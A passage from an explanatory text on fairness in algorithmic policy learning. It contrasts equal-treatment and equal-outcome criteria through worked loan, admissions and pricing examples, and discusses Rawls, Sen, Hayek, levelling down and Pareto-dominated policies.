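Bian and colleagues avoid this by judging fairness on a separate outcome. In their motor insurance data, this is the customer's welfare, which they define as minus the company's reward from that customer. The welfare gap is then the same size as the revenue gap, so the equal-value rule would give the same verdict with either outcome. The max-min rule would not, because it raises the average premium of the group that pays least when the outcome is revenue, but lowers the average premium of the group that pays most when the outcome is welfare. This measure of welfare also leaves out what customers get for their money. Bian and colleagues warn that an insurer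 may approve one group's claims less often or pay them more slowly.

Personalised pricing offers even more outcomes to choose from. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, used a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price. They estimated that 24.2% of people on low incomes would buy the vaccine if a seller charged everyone the single most profitable price, and that 27.5% would buy it if prices were based on each person's characteristics. They also estimated that personalised prices would raise revenue by just under 2%.

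People on low incomes generally got lower prices than people on high incomes, so this scheme fails a test of equal prices even though it gets more of the poor vaccinated. A test of equal health benefits would need data on how much the vaccine helps each group, which a survey of buying intentions doesn't contain. Average spending would be a particularly bad measure of the burden on customers, because people who can't afford the vaccine spend nothing. Willingness to pay is an unreliable measure of benefit because, as Kallus and Zhou point out, poorer households may turn down preventive health care for lack of money, and may benefit more than others if they get it.

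### The case for value fairness

Decisions matter because of how they affect people's lives. An employment office that counts only the training places it hands out will overlook disadvantages it could have addressed.

Frauen and colleagues trace the max-min rule to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions. Hertweck and colleagues, following Heidari and colleagues, give the algorithm the role that such institutions play in theories of justice. This is plausible for a national employment office but much less so for one bank among many. The gender with the lower average is also not the same group as Rawls's least advantaged, so a max-min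 rule for women and men can give a loan to a surgeon's daughter ahead of a cleaner's son.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a more direct argument in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). Sen imagines a person with a disability who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else. A society that maximises total utility will give less income to the disabled person, who was already worse off. The first row of the table has the same pattern. Women earn less and gain less from each loan, so the unrestricted policy gives them no loans.

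Sen proposed comparing people's basic capabilities, meaning what they are able to do, such as move around or meet their nutritional needs, instead of equalising their utility. A disabled person with a cheerful disposition or low expectations may be as content as anyone else and still be unable to get about. If Y is a salary, value fairness compares a resource, and if Y comes from a satisfaction survey, it may miss a disadvantage people have got used to. Sen's argument supports judging policies by their effects on people, but it also means a decision maker has to defend the choice of outcome before defending any rule for comparing groups.

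### Must a policy make up for differences it did not cause?

The lender in the example did not set anyone's salary. Schools, families and employers all influenced salaries, so it seems unfair to hold the lender responsible for them. Comparing gains instead of levels partly answers this objection, since it ignores the 6,000-dollar difference that existed before any loans. But women also gain less from each loan, perhaps because employers promote them more slowly, and the lender didn't cause that either. Equal gains require 60 loans for women and 40 for men, so ten men who would get a loan under an even split go without one, perhaps because of how employers treat women.

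One reply is that the lender's choice does create some of the difference. Under the unrestricted policy, the gap grows from 6,000 to 12,000 dollars, and it would not have grown if the lender had made no loans. The policy that gives both groups equal gains leaves the gap at 6,000. So someone who thinks a policy should be judged only on the differences it creates has a reason to support equal gains. With an even split, the gap grows by 1,000 dollars through the combined effect of the loans and the employers' behaviour. The disagreement is then about whether a lender is responsible for effects it can foresee but which depend on what others do.

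The objection is also weaker for some decision makers than for others. A hospital treats injuries it did not cause, and few people think this is unfair to the hospital. Boehmer and Kreisel mention the Fairer Scotland Duty, which requires certain public bodies to consider how their decisions could reduce inequalities of outcome. Such bodies have reason to look at levels. But men who would lose loans from a private lender can reasonably ask why they should bear the burden of a problem that a government could address through taxes or employment law.

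It helps to find out why the groups benefit differently. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) starts from benefit fairness, the principle that people who would benefit equally from a treatment should be treated alike whatever their group. This can still produce unequal treatment rates if one group tends to benefit more. In the paper's example of cancer surgery, clinicians divide the difference in benefit into a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through other characteristics, and associations that the attribute does not cause. They find that the indirect effect accounts for most of the difference. A lender could analyze its borrowers' salaries in the same way. If women gain less from loans because the lender's own staff give them worse advice about courses, the lender can no longer attribute the difference to others.

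## Why do the two criteria conflict, and when can one policy meet both?

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people differ so much that treating them equally must leave them in unequal positions, and that the only way to put them in equal positions would be to treat them differently. He wrote of equality before the law and material equality that "we can achieve either the one or the other, but not both". *Beyond Hayekian Equality* (Haeffele and Storr, 2023) summarises his position as support for equality before the law, and perhaps for procedural equality of opportunity, but not for material equality.

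A lender can sometimes satisfy both action fairness and value fairness when the comparison is between groups, although Hayek's argument, applied to lending, implies that the two exclude each other. Hayek reasoned from differences between individuals, but two groups of very different individuals can have the same average, and a lender can sometimes use one difference between the groups to offset another.

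### Three sources of a value gap

Suppose the lender's policy ignores gender, so it meets the conditional version of action fairness. Write 1 for men and 0 for women. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the shares of men and of women who have covariates x, and let τ₁(x) and τ₀(x) be the loan's effect on men and on women with those covariates. Men's group value is their average without any loans plus whatever the policy adds:

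V₁(π) = E₁[Y(0)] + Σₓ p₁(x) π(x) τ₁(x)

Women's value has the same form. Subtract it from men's, then add and subtract Σₓ p₁(x) π(x) τ₀(x), and the value gap V₁(π) − V₀(π) becomes the sum of three parts:

- Baseline: E₁[Y(0)] − E₀[Y(0)]
- Response: Σₓ p₁(x) π(x) [τ₁(x) − τ₀(x)]
- Composition: Σₓ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] π(x) τ₀(x)

The baseline part is the gap that would exist if the lender turned everyone down. The response part arises when the same loan does more for a man than for a woman with the same covariates. The composition part arises when women and men have different covariates, so that a rule based on those covariates reaches them differently or reaches people who benefit differently. (All of this assumes that applicants take the loans they are offered and that one person's loan doesn't affect anyone else.)

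Action fairness requires only that the same π(x) apply to both groups, so none of these parts has to be zero. The lender can't change the baseline, and it can change the other two parts only by changing who gets loans.

The composition part can produce a gap even if gender makes no difference to anyone's salary. Take the 100 women and 100 men from earlier, where 40 of the women and 80 of the men want to study engineering. Suppose a loan adds 5,000 dollars to an engineer's salary and 1,000 to anyone else's, and that women and men would earn the same without loans. If the lender lends only to engineering applicants, men gain 4,000 dollars on average and women 2,000. Lending to every applicant makes the lending rates equal but still leaves a gap, with men gaining 4,200 dollars on average and women 2,600.

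### A lender that can meet both criteria

In the worked example by Frauen and colleagues, the unrestricted policy lends only to men with high grades. Half of each gender has high grades, so the example has no composition part. As before, outcomes run from −1 for a lower salary to 1 for a higher one.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Outcome with a loan | Outcome without | Effect of the loan |
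|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 10% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Men, low grades | 40% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Women, high grades | 10% | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Men, high grades | 40% | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Let π(L) and π(H) be the chances of a loan for applicants with low and high grades under a policy that ignores gender. Averaging over the grades gives

V₀ = 1 − ½π(L) − π(H)

V₁ = ½ − ½π(L) + ½π(H)

Women are 20% of the applicants, so the policy value is 0.6 − 0.5π(L) + 0.2π(H). The best action-fair policy therefore refuses everyone with low grades and lends to everyone with high grades. This policy harms the women who get loans, but men with high grades outnumber them four to one.

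The gap between men and women is −½ + 1.5π(H). To close it, the lender must set π(H) to 1/3, which means lending to a randomly chosen third of the applicants with high grades.

| Policy | Who gets a loan | Women's value | Men's value | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loans | Nobody | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Unrestricted | Men with high grades | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best action-fair policy | Everyone with high grades | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
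| Best policy meeting both criteria | A random third of those with high grades | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Frauen and colleagues add the values for low and high grades instead of averaging them, so the group values in their derivations are twice as large as those given here. Their formula gives women a value of 2 under the unrestricted policy, although no outcome can exceed 1. The mistake doesn't affect which policies are best, except that a cap on the gap must be twice as large to have the same effect. With the averages, a lender that tolerates a gap of α can raise the chance of a loan for high grades to (1 + 2α)/3. At α = 1, the cap no longer restricts an action-fair lender.

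The unrestricted policy already satisfies value fairness, so the conflict appears only when the lender must ignore gender. Under the best action-fair policy, the baseline part is −0.5, because women do better than men without loans. The response part is +1.5, because half the men have high grades and a loan's effect on them is 3 points better than its effect on women with the same grades. The composition part is 0, so the total gap is 1 in men's favour.

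The policy that meets both criteria keeps the baseline part at −0.5 and cuts the response part to +0.5. It closes the gap by giving loans to some women whom the loans harm. This works only if value means the level people end up at. If the lender compares gains instead, the baseline part drops out, and the lender can close the gap only by refusing everyone with high grades. Because a loan harms everyone with low grades, the best policy that meets both criteria is then to make no loans.

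### How much the split explains

The sociologists Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, split gaps between groups in a related way. They studied how graduating from college contributes to the income gap between the children of richer and poorer parents. Besides a baseline, they distinguish

- prevalence, for a difference in how often the groups receive the treatment,
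- effect, for a difference in what it does for the groups on average, and
- selection, for a difference in how well it reaches the people in each group who benefit most.

Selection is the covariance between receiving the treatment and benefiting from it in one group, minus the same covariance in the other.

Their split of the gap shows why grades are such a poor basis for lending to women in Frauen and colleagues' example. Half of each gender gets a loan under the best action-fair policy, so prevalence contributes nothing to the gap. A loan's average effect is 0 for men and −1.5 for women, which contributes 0.75. Selection contributes another 0.75, because lending to applicants with high grades reaches the men whom a loan helps and the women whom it harms most. If the lender gave the same number of loans by lottery among all applicants, the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.25, but the policy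 value would fall from 0.8 to 0.45.

Yu and Elwert also point out that the baseline and effect parts depend on which action counts as "no treatment". Suppose a lender normally approves every application and treats refusal as the intervention. In the example, if everyone received a loan, men's average would be 0.5 and women's would be −0.5, so the baseline part is now +1. The response part is 0, because the policy refuses only people with low grades, and refusal benefits women and men with low grades equally. The policy and the gap are the same as before, but the gap now seems to come from the baseline rather than from unequal responses.

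This is a problem for anyone who wants to hold a decision maker responsible only for the part of the gap it creates. For student loans, refusal is the obvious starting point because it leaves people as they were. An employment office that must send each job seeker to one of two courses has no such starting point, so the part of the gap attributed to the office depends on which course is labelled the starting point, as well as on facts about women and men.

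### Equal outcomes for people with the same covariates

Bian and colleagues compare the outcomes of women and men with the same covariates, and prove when a policy can make those outcomes equal. Their proof is algebraic, but the result is easier to see in a graph. For a single value x of the covariates, the horizontal axis shows the chance of a loan, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the expected outcome. Each gender has a straight line that runs from its expected outcome without a loan to its expected outcome with one.

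Each line's range of heights shows the outcomes the lender can give that gender. If the lender may give women and men different chances, it can equalise their outcomes if and only if the two ranges overlap. If it must give them the same chance, the lines have to meet somewhere between 0 and 1 for the outcomes to be equal. The table shows three cases, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

| Women, without → with a loan | Men, without → with a loan | Do the ranges overlap? | Do the lines meet? |
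|---|---|---|---|
| 30 → 34 | 36 → 42 | No | No |
| 30 → 45 | 40 → 50 | Yes, from 40 to 45 | No |
| 30 → 40 | 32 → 36 | Yes, from 32 to 36 | Yes, at a chance of 1/3 |

The middle row shows the conflict Hayek described. The lender can bring both women and men to 45,000 dollars only by lending to all of the women and half of the men, even though they have the same covariates. If it gives women and men the same chance of a loan, men always end up with more.

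In the top row, no lending policy equalises the outcomes. A lender can still minimise the gap, as one of the constraints in *Pragmatic Fairness* (2024) aims to do. Here the smallest gap, 2,000 dollars, again requires lending to every woman and to no man. But the two criteria don't have to conflict when equality is impossible. In a numerical example that Bian and colleagues use for another purpose, one group is ahead by 1 without the action and by 0.5 with it. The action helps the group that is behind and slightly harms the group that is ahead, so treating everyone gives the smallest possible gap.

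Bian and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the overlap condition in two forms. If the same action is better for both groups, the group that does worse under that action must still do at least as well as either group would under the other action. If the groups do better under opposite actions, neither group may do better than the other under both actions. Bian and colleagues interpret both forms as requiring that the sensitive attribute have only a moderate influence on outcomes. This fits the first form well, but the second allows an influence of any size, provided it favors a different group under each action.

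Their Proposition 2 covers doubly fair policies. One exists if and only if, at every x, no group is strictly ahead under both actions. If f₀(x, a) and f₁(x, a) are women's and men's expected outcomes under action a, the lines meet at

π(x) = [f₀(x, 0) − f₁(x, 0)] / [f₀(x, 0) − f₁(x, 0) + f₁(x, 1) − f₀(x, 1)]

The numerator is women's lead without a loan, and the denominator is that lead plus men's lead with a loan. In Frauen and colleagues' example, women with high grades lead by 1 without a loan and men lead by 2 with one, so the chance is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, the same as before.

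A doubly fair policy is not always unique when it exists, although Proposition 2 also states that it is. At low grades in the example, women and men have the same outcomes with and without a loan, so the two lines coincide, the formula gives 0/0, and any chance of a loan is doubly fair. Frauen and colleagues set the chance to 0 because a loan harms everyone with low grades. In their proof, Bian and colleagues divide by the denominator without checking that it is nonzero.

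Where the lines meet at a single point, only one policy meets both criteria, so the lender has no choice to optimise and the result can be poor. In the bottom row of the table, a loan benefits everyone, and lending to everyone would give women 40,000 dollars and men 36,000. Under the only doubly fair policy, the lender would refuse two thirds of applicants, and both genders would end up at about 33,300 dollars.

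A decision maker also has more freedom when there are more than two actions. Bian and colleagues write the problem as a set of linear equations in the probabilities of the actions. In an example by Bearth and colleagues, female job seekers gain more from vocational training and male job seekers gain more from computer courses. Suppose women gain 10 months in work from vocational training and 2 from a computer course, while men gain 4 and 8. If both genders have equal starting points and these are the only two options, the only doubly fair policy is to give everyone a 50% chance of each course, and both genders gain 6 months on average. Now suppose the employment office can also offer a wage subsidy that gains everyone 7 months. It can subsidise everyone, or subsidise the same share of women and men and give the rest a 50% chance of each course. All of these policies are doubly fair.

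The same graph works for the counterfactual versions of the criteria, but with different lines. For Nancy, who scored 59 on the university's test, one line represents her as a woman with that score, and the other represents her as a man with a counterfactual score of 50. A doubly fair policy exists for her if the lines meet. The university must estimate the counterfactual score as well as the outcomes, and an error in either can move the meeting point or make it disappear.

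### Equal averages are easier to reach

The equal-value rule compares only the group averages, so higher outcomes for women at one x can offset higher outcomes for men at another. Suppose that, whether or not they get a loan, men with high grades earn 2,000 dollars more than women with high grades, and women with low grades earn 2,000 dollars more than men with low grades. If half of each gender has high grades and loans add the same amount to everyone's salary, any policy that ignores gender gives women and men equal average salaries but leaves the 2,000-dollar gap between women and men with the same grades.

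Lotteries make equal averages possible in many other cases. Suppose policy A leaves men ahead by a and policy B leaves women ahead by b, and both ignore gender. For each applicant, the lender follows A with probability b/(a + b) and B otherwise. The mixture also ignores gender, and its gap is

[b/(a + b)] · a − [a/(a + b)] · b = 0

In Frauen and colleagues' example, lending to everyone with high grades leaves men ahead by 1, and lending to nobody leaves women ahead by 0.5. These gaps cancel on average if the lender follows the first policy with probability 0.5/1.5, which is again 1/3, and the second policy otherwise.

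The lender can check in advance whether two such policies exist. Treating everyone with covariates x changes the gap by

w(x) = p₁(x) τ₁(x) − p₀(x) τ₀(x)

so the gap under any policy that ignores gender is the baseline plus Σₓ π(x) w(x). Treating only the people for whom w(x) is negative gives the lowest possible gap, and treating only those for whom it is positive gives the highest. A policy with equal averages exists if and only if zero lies between the two. If the lender has a budget, it must find the lowest and highest gaps among the policies it can afford, but the argument is otherwise the same.

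The argument depends on lotteries. If the lender in Frauen and colleagues' example has to make a definite decision for each grade, it has four possible rules, and each leaves a gap of either −0.5 or +1. With a lottery, two women with the same grades can get different decisions. That doesn't violate action fairness, since the difference comes from chance rather than gender, but a bank would probably find it hard to explain to the woman who loses.

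Even when equal averages are possible, they can require a strange policy. In the engineering example, a loan is worth 5,000 dollars to applicants who will study engineering and 1,000 dollars to the others. Lending only to the engineering applicants puts men ahead by 2,000 dollars on average, and lending only to the others puts women ahead by 400, so some mix of the two must close the gap. The best such policy lends to everyone who isn't going to study engineering and to one in five of those who are. Men and women then each gain 1,000 dollars on average, far less than the 4,200 and 2,600 they would gain if everyone got a loan.

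The two criteria do not conflict for this lender under Bian and colleagues' definition of value fairness. Women and men with the same subject have the same outcomes under every policy that ignores gender, so lending to everyone meets both criteria.

The version of action fairness matters just as much. The policy that lends to one in five engineers gives loans to 68% of women and 36% of men, so it violates the independence version. If the lender knows only each applicant's subject, the independence version requires the same chance p for everyone. Men are then ahead by 1,600p dollars on average, so the averages are equal only if the lender lends to nobody. Mixing policies is also less reliable under this version. Two policies can each be independent of gender while their mixture is not, because the covariates they use may be related differently among women than among men. The mixture keeps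 the average lending rates equal, but individual chances may be distributed differently around that average for women and men.

Hayek would still have rejected the equal-value rule, because he objected to imposing any deliberately chosen pattern of distribution on society. But he allowed that when a government has to act anyway and can choose between methods, it may well prefer one that incidentally reduces inequality. A public lender choosing among policies that all ignore gender is in a similar position.

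### When the max-min rule gives the same answer

In Frauen and colleagues' first example, the max-min rule and the equal-value rule agree once the lender has to ignore gender. Under both rules, the lender gives loans to a third of the applicants with high grades. Their Lemma 2 states when the two rules agree, and its conditions are the same in the conference version.

The lemma applies to two groups, a cap of zero, and a policy that satisfies the max-min rule among action-fair policies. Its main condition is that this policy could still do more for the worse-off group for some covariates that occur in both groups. That is, for people in the worse-off group with those covariates, the policy either withholds a loan that would help them, at least some of the time, or sometimes grants one that would harm them.

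Suppose this condition holds but women have a lower average value than men. The lender can then raise women's average by slightly changing the chance of a loan for people with those covariates. Men's average may fall, but if the change is small enough, it stays above women's original average. The change therefore raises the lower of the two group values, which is impossible if the original policy satisfied the max-min rule. So the two groups must have equal values under the original policy.

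The converse of the lemma also holds. When two groups have equal values, the policy value equals their shared value. The max-min policy has equal values, so the best action-fair policy with equal values must give the groups at least as much. It cannot give them more, because the max-min policy already makes the lowest value as high as possible. It therefore also satisfies the max-min rule.

If a gap remains under the max-min rule, the worse-off group must already be getting the decisions that are best for it. The bottom row of the salary table is such a case. Lending to everyone satisfies the max-min rule and leaves men at 36,000 dollars and women at 40,000, but men can't get any more loans. The equal-value rule with a cap of zero instead lowers both groups to about 33,300 dollars.

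Frauen and colleagues give another case, in which no action-fair policy closes the gap between women's and men's average outcomes. A loan raises women's outcomes from −1 to 0 whatever their grades. It raises men's from 0 to 1 if they have low grades and from 0 to 2 if they have high grades. With half of each gender in each grade, as before, the max-min rule lends to everyone, and women average 0 and men 1.5. An action-fair lender cannot get the gap below 1, and it reaches 1 only by refusing everyone with high grades. If it still lends to everyone with low grades, women average −0.5 and men 0.5, so both groups are worse off than under the max-min rule. A lender that may use gender can close the gap by lending to every woman and no man, which gives everyone an outcome of 0.

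The proof also works only for the conditional version of action fairness, although Frauen and colleagues define action fairness by independence. Changing the chance of a loan for one set of covariates can make lending rates unequal, so the independence version may forbid the change the proof relies on. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's subject, and a loan raises the salaries of the 40 women who want to study engineering by 1,000 dollars, lowers those of the other 60 women by 1,000 dollars, and doesn't affect men's. Without loans, women average 30,000 dollars and men 36,000. Under independence, everyone must have the same chance of a loan, and raising that chance lowers women's average, so under the max-min rule the lender makes no loans. The lemma's condition holds, because the women who want to study engineering would gain from loans they don't get, but the gap stays at 6,000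 dollars.

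## What does each criterion cost, and who bears the cost?

A fairness criterion can lower the policy value, make the better-off group worse off, and even harm the group that the decision maker wanted to help. The fall in policy value is the easiest to report, but because the policy value is a weighted average of the group values, it can fall only slightly when one group loses a lot. In the first loan example, action fairness lowered the policy value by only 0.2. Men lost nothing, while women, who were a fifth of the applicants, lost one point on average.

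These costs are measured against the unrestricted policy, so a bank whose loan officers have been turning down good female applicants might adopt a fair policy and still do better than before on all three counts. The costs are also less meaningful if the outcome Y is a poor measure. If Y is a manager's rating and managers underrate women, a fall in the policy value may not be a real loss.

### A gap that only losses can close

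In the second loan example by Frauen and colleagues, loans help everyone but help men with high grades most, and no action-fair policy closes the gap. Women are again 20% of the applicants. The group values are

V₀ = −1 + ½π₀(L) + ½π₀(H)

V₁ = ½π₁(L) + π₁(H)

where π₀ and π₁ are the chances of a loan for women and for men.

| Who gets a loan | Women's value | Men's value | Gap | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
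| Everyone | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Every woman and no man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone with low grades | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Nobody | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

Lending to everyone is the unrestricted policy. It satisfies action fairness and the max-min rule. The only criterion it can fail is the equal-value rule, which it fails if the cap is below 1.5.

A lender that may use gender can meet any cap on the gap between men and women, but only by refusing loans to men, because women already have the best outcome they can get. Each 0.1 reduction in the gap lowers men's average outcome by 0.1 and the policy value by 0.08.

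If the lender must ignore gender, the gap is 1 + ½π(H). Loans to people with low grades help both groups equally, so the lender can narrow the gap only by refusing people with high grades, including women. Narrowing the gap by 0.1 now lowers the value for men by 0.2 and for women by 0.1, and the policy value falls by 0.18. Action fairness has more than doubled the loss in policy value from narrowing the gap, and women now bear part of that loss.

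Unlike the equal-value rule, the max-min rule can never leave the lowest group value below its level under the unrestricted policy, provided that policy is among the options. But it sets no limit on how much the better-off group may lose. If women average 30,000 dollars and men 42,000, a policy that takes 5,000 dollars from every man to give every woman 10 dollars counts as an improvement under the max-min rule. A decision maker who only wants to help the worse-off group therefore has little reason to choose the equal-value rule. It makes sense only for someone who thinks the gap is bad in itself or has harmful effects that Y does not include.

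### The levelling-down objection

When the lender refuses every man to close the gap, men lose and nobody gains. Philosophers use such cases against strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters in the distribution of goods. In one example, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If all three stay, they all drown, and a strict egalitarian has to prefer this because it is equal. Many critics hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

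Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that researchers on fair prediction have become strict egalitarians, mostly without intending to. In the paper's example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its engineers first relabel some Black patients from low risk to high risk, choosing from those about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, and a gap remains. The engineers can still close it by relabelling white patients from high risk to low risk, but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

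Standard methods do this because they select the most accurate predictions that satisfy the equality condition. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the software changes those in both groups. Helping only the disadvantaged group would mean changing more certain predictions. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the software changed predictions in both groups or only helped the disadvantaged group.

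In policy learning with a single outcome, the unrestricted policy already includes every change that would help one group without harming the other, so closing a gap from there always makes at least one group worse off. It matters whether the other group gains anything in return. When a lender has only 100 loans, each loan it takes from a man can go to a woman, which is a transfer. In the second loan example there is no limit on loans, so refusing a man does nothing for women, which is levelling down. Readers can easily tell the two apart if the lender publishes each group's value along with the gap.

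### How egalitarians reply

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. A pluralist can say that refusing every man improves the situation in one respect but makes it much worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection well, but it doesn't justify the equal-value rule. A fixed cap requires the lender to close the gap however much harm that does, whereas a pluralist would want to know the harm first.

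Another reply is that one group's advantage can harm the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss American colleges that gave prestigious men's sports far more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so equality required some cuts to the men's budgets. They think this reasoning applies poorly to cancer screening, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from anyone else. Salaries may fall in between. If men's higher salaries push up rents, loans to men make women worse off even though women's salaries stay the same. In that case, the lender should measure what people have left after rent, because a smaller salary gap is only a rough substitute for that.

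Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, to support same-sex couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a system's performance for the advantaged group until its owner improves it for everyone. This depends on people noticing and on someone being able to fix the problem, so a bank that quietly refuses men puts no pressure on anyone. The motive also matters. Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them. The closure treated everyone the same, but it still conveyed to Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

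Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality conditions with a minimum for each group, such as a share of cancers that the system must catch. Lowering one group's results never helps meet a minimum, so a group's performance falls only when that is necessary to help another. Applied to group values, the condition is Vₛ(π) ≥ c for every group. Raising c as far as possible gives the max-min rule, and a lower c limits how much the better-off group must give up.

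A minimum helps people only if it applies to something that is good for them. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use minimums for the rate of favourable decisions. In the first loan example, a minimum lending rate for women would harm every woman who got a loan because of it. If the number of loans is fixed, raising one group's lending rate also lowers the other's.

### Causal criteria and dominated policies

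Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that several causal criteria almost always lead to policies that nobody in a large class of decision makers would choose. One of these criteria is counterfactual fairness, which corresponds to the counterfactual version of action fairness. Their example is a college that can admit only a certain share of applicants. Its decision makers judge the admission of an applicant with characteristics x by

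u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1[under-represented group]

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second adds λ for applicants from the under-represented group. Each decision maker has their own λ, which is zero or more. A policy is strongly Pareto-dominated if there is another feasible policy that every decision maker prefers. Dominance here is about decision makers' preferences, not the values of the groups as it is elsewhere.

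The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group. They can disagree only about comparisons between groups.
- Utility varies smoothly across applicants, so large numbers of them are not exactly tied.
- Each group can contain applicants who are worth admitting.

Under these assumptions, any policy that exactly satisfies one of the criteria is strongly Pareto-dominated for almost every possible population. "Almost every" means, roughly, that a population drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

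The proof is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalised odds. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college must admit the same share of each race. It must also admit the same share of each race among those who would not graduate. An undominated policy must use a pass mark for each race, since otherwise it would reject some applicants in favour of weaker ones from the same group. With two groups, the number of places and the first requirement determine both pass marks. The second requirement can then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population can break it.

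Counterfactual fairness can even require the college to admit by lottery. Suppose the college knows only race and test scores, and an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other race. The applicants with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance, on average, as the people they might have been in the other group. That average can equal the highest chance only if all of those people have the highest chance too. Since they might have had any score, everyone must have the same chance of admission. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may select by age but still not by test score.

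This argument fails if race changes everyone's score by the same number of points. The college can then satisfy the criterion by setting pass marks for each race that many points apart. Bian and colleagues' calculation for Nancy assumes such a uniform shift, so their university could still select on test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues think uniform shifts would be rare in practice. They also found that undominated policies can sometimes meet one criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that rejected applicants of different races would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted.

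A supporter of action fairness has good replies to the theorem. None of its decision makers values equal treatment for its own sake, so the theorem shows that equal treatment means giving up some of what they do value, which few people would deny. It does not measure how much they give up, and a policy counts as dominated even if it is only slightly worse than another. The best alternatives also set a separate pass mark for each race, so their advantages will not persuade someone who objects to using race in admissions.

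Under the conditions of Lemma 1 by Frauen and colleagues, the unrestricted policy gives each group its highest possible value, so any policy that gives a group less is Pareto-dominated. A criterion that rules out all the unrestricted policies therefore leaves the lender with only dominated policies. This is no longer true when the number of loans is limited, because moving loans from men to women helps one group and harms the other.

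Corbett-Davies and Goel make a related argument about criteria that compare groups' error rates. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Its error rates for each group depend on everyone in the group, including people whose risk is far from 20%. If risk is distributed differently in the two groups, the error rates will usually differ even though the bank applies the same limit to everyone. To equalise them, the bank has to approve riskier applicants from one group or refuse safer ones from the other. In the 2023 version of their paper, written with Nilforoshan and two others, they conclude that criteria that limit disparities typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, as do criteria that limit the influence of protected characteristics. But they don't think a single limit is always best, because a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth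 by using different lending standards for different groups.

### Choosing the fairest efficient policy

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) avoid dominated policies by considering efficiency first and fairness second. They assume a policymaker who always prefers a policy that is better for one group and no worse for the other. The policymaker therefore finds all the Pareto-efficient policies and picks the least unfair of them, using whatever measure of unfairness seems appropriate.

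In the earlier loan example, each of 100 loans adds 4,000 dollars to a woman's salary or 6,000 to a man's. Every way of sharing out all 100 loans is Pareto-efficient. If unfairness is the gap in gains, the rule selects 60 loans for women and 40 for men. Making no loans would also equalise the gains, at zero, but the rule excludes it as dominated. In the second loan example, lending to everyone is the only efficient policy, so the rule selects it despite the gap of 1.5.

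The policymaker doesn't have to decide in advance how much each group's welfare should count, but the order of priorities is rigid. The rule excludes a policy that would halve the gap if that policy costs one group a dollar and gives the other nothing. Among Pareto-optimal policies, it allows any loss to one group for the slightest improvement in fairness. Frauen and colleagues point out that the method considers only Pareto-optimal policies. It therefore can't help a lender that has to meet a cap on the gap if no Pareto-optimal policy meets it.

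Bian and colleagues raise the more technical objection that Viviano and Bradic's method can miss some efficient policies, because it maximises weighted averages of the groups' welfare. Suppose three policies give women and men values of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are efficient, because none dominates another. But whatever the weights, (4, 4) has a weighted average of 4 and one of the other two has at least 5, so maximising the average never selects (4, 4). Bian and colleagues' method can find such policies. The objection does not apply if the decision maker can choose between policies by lottery, because tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each group 5 on average, which is better than (4, 4).

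### Putting fairness into the objective

*Learning to be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) takes a consequentialist approach, which judges policies by their results. Its objective includes preferences about both outcomes and spending parity, meaning equal spending on each group. The decision maker then chooses the policy that best balances the two.

The lender with 100 loans could maximise the total gain in salaries minus a penalty of λ dollars for each extra loan that one group receives. Moving one loan from a man to a woman lowers the total gain by 2,000 dollars and reduces the difference between the groups by two loans. The lender therefore gives every loan to men if λ is below 1,000 dollars and splits the loans evenly if λ is above 1,000. A rule requiring an even split would have the same effect as a high λ, but the lender would not have to decide whether parity was worth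 1,000 dollars for each loan of difference.

This approach does not rule out levelling down. If the lender in the second example may use gender and maximises V(π) − λ · gap, it refuses every man once λ exceeds 0.8. The lender can prevent this by giving extra weight to the worse-off group's value instead of penalising the gap, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. A loss to men with no gain to women then always counts as worse.

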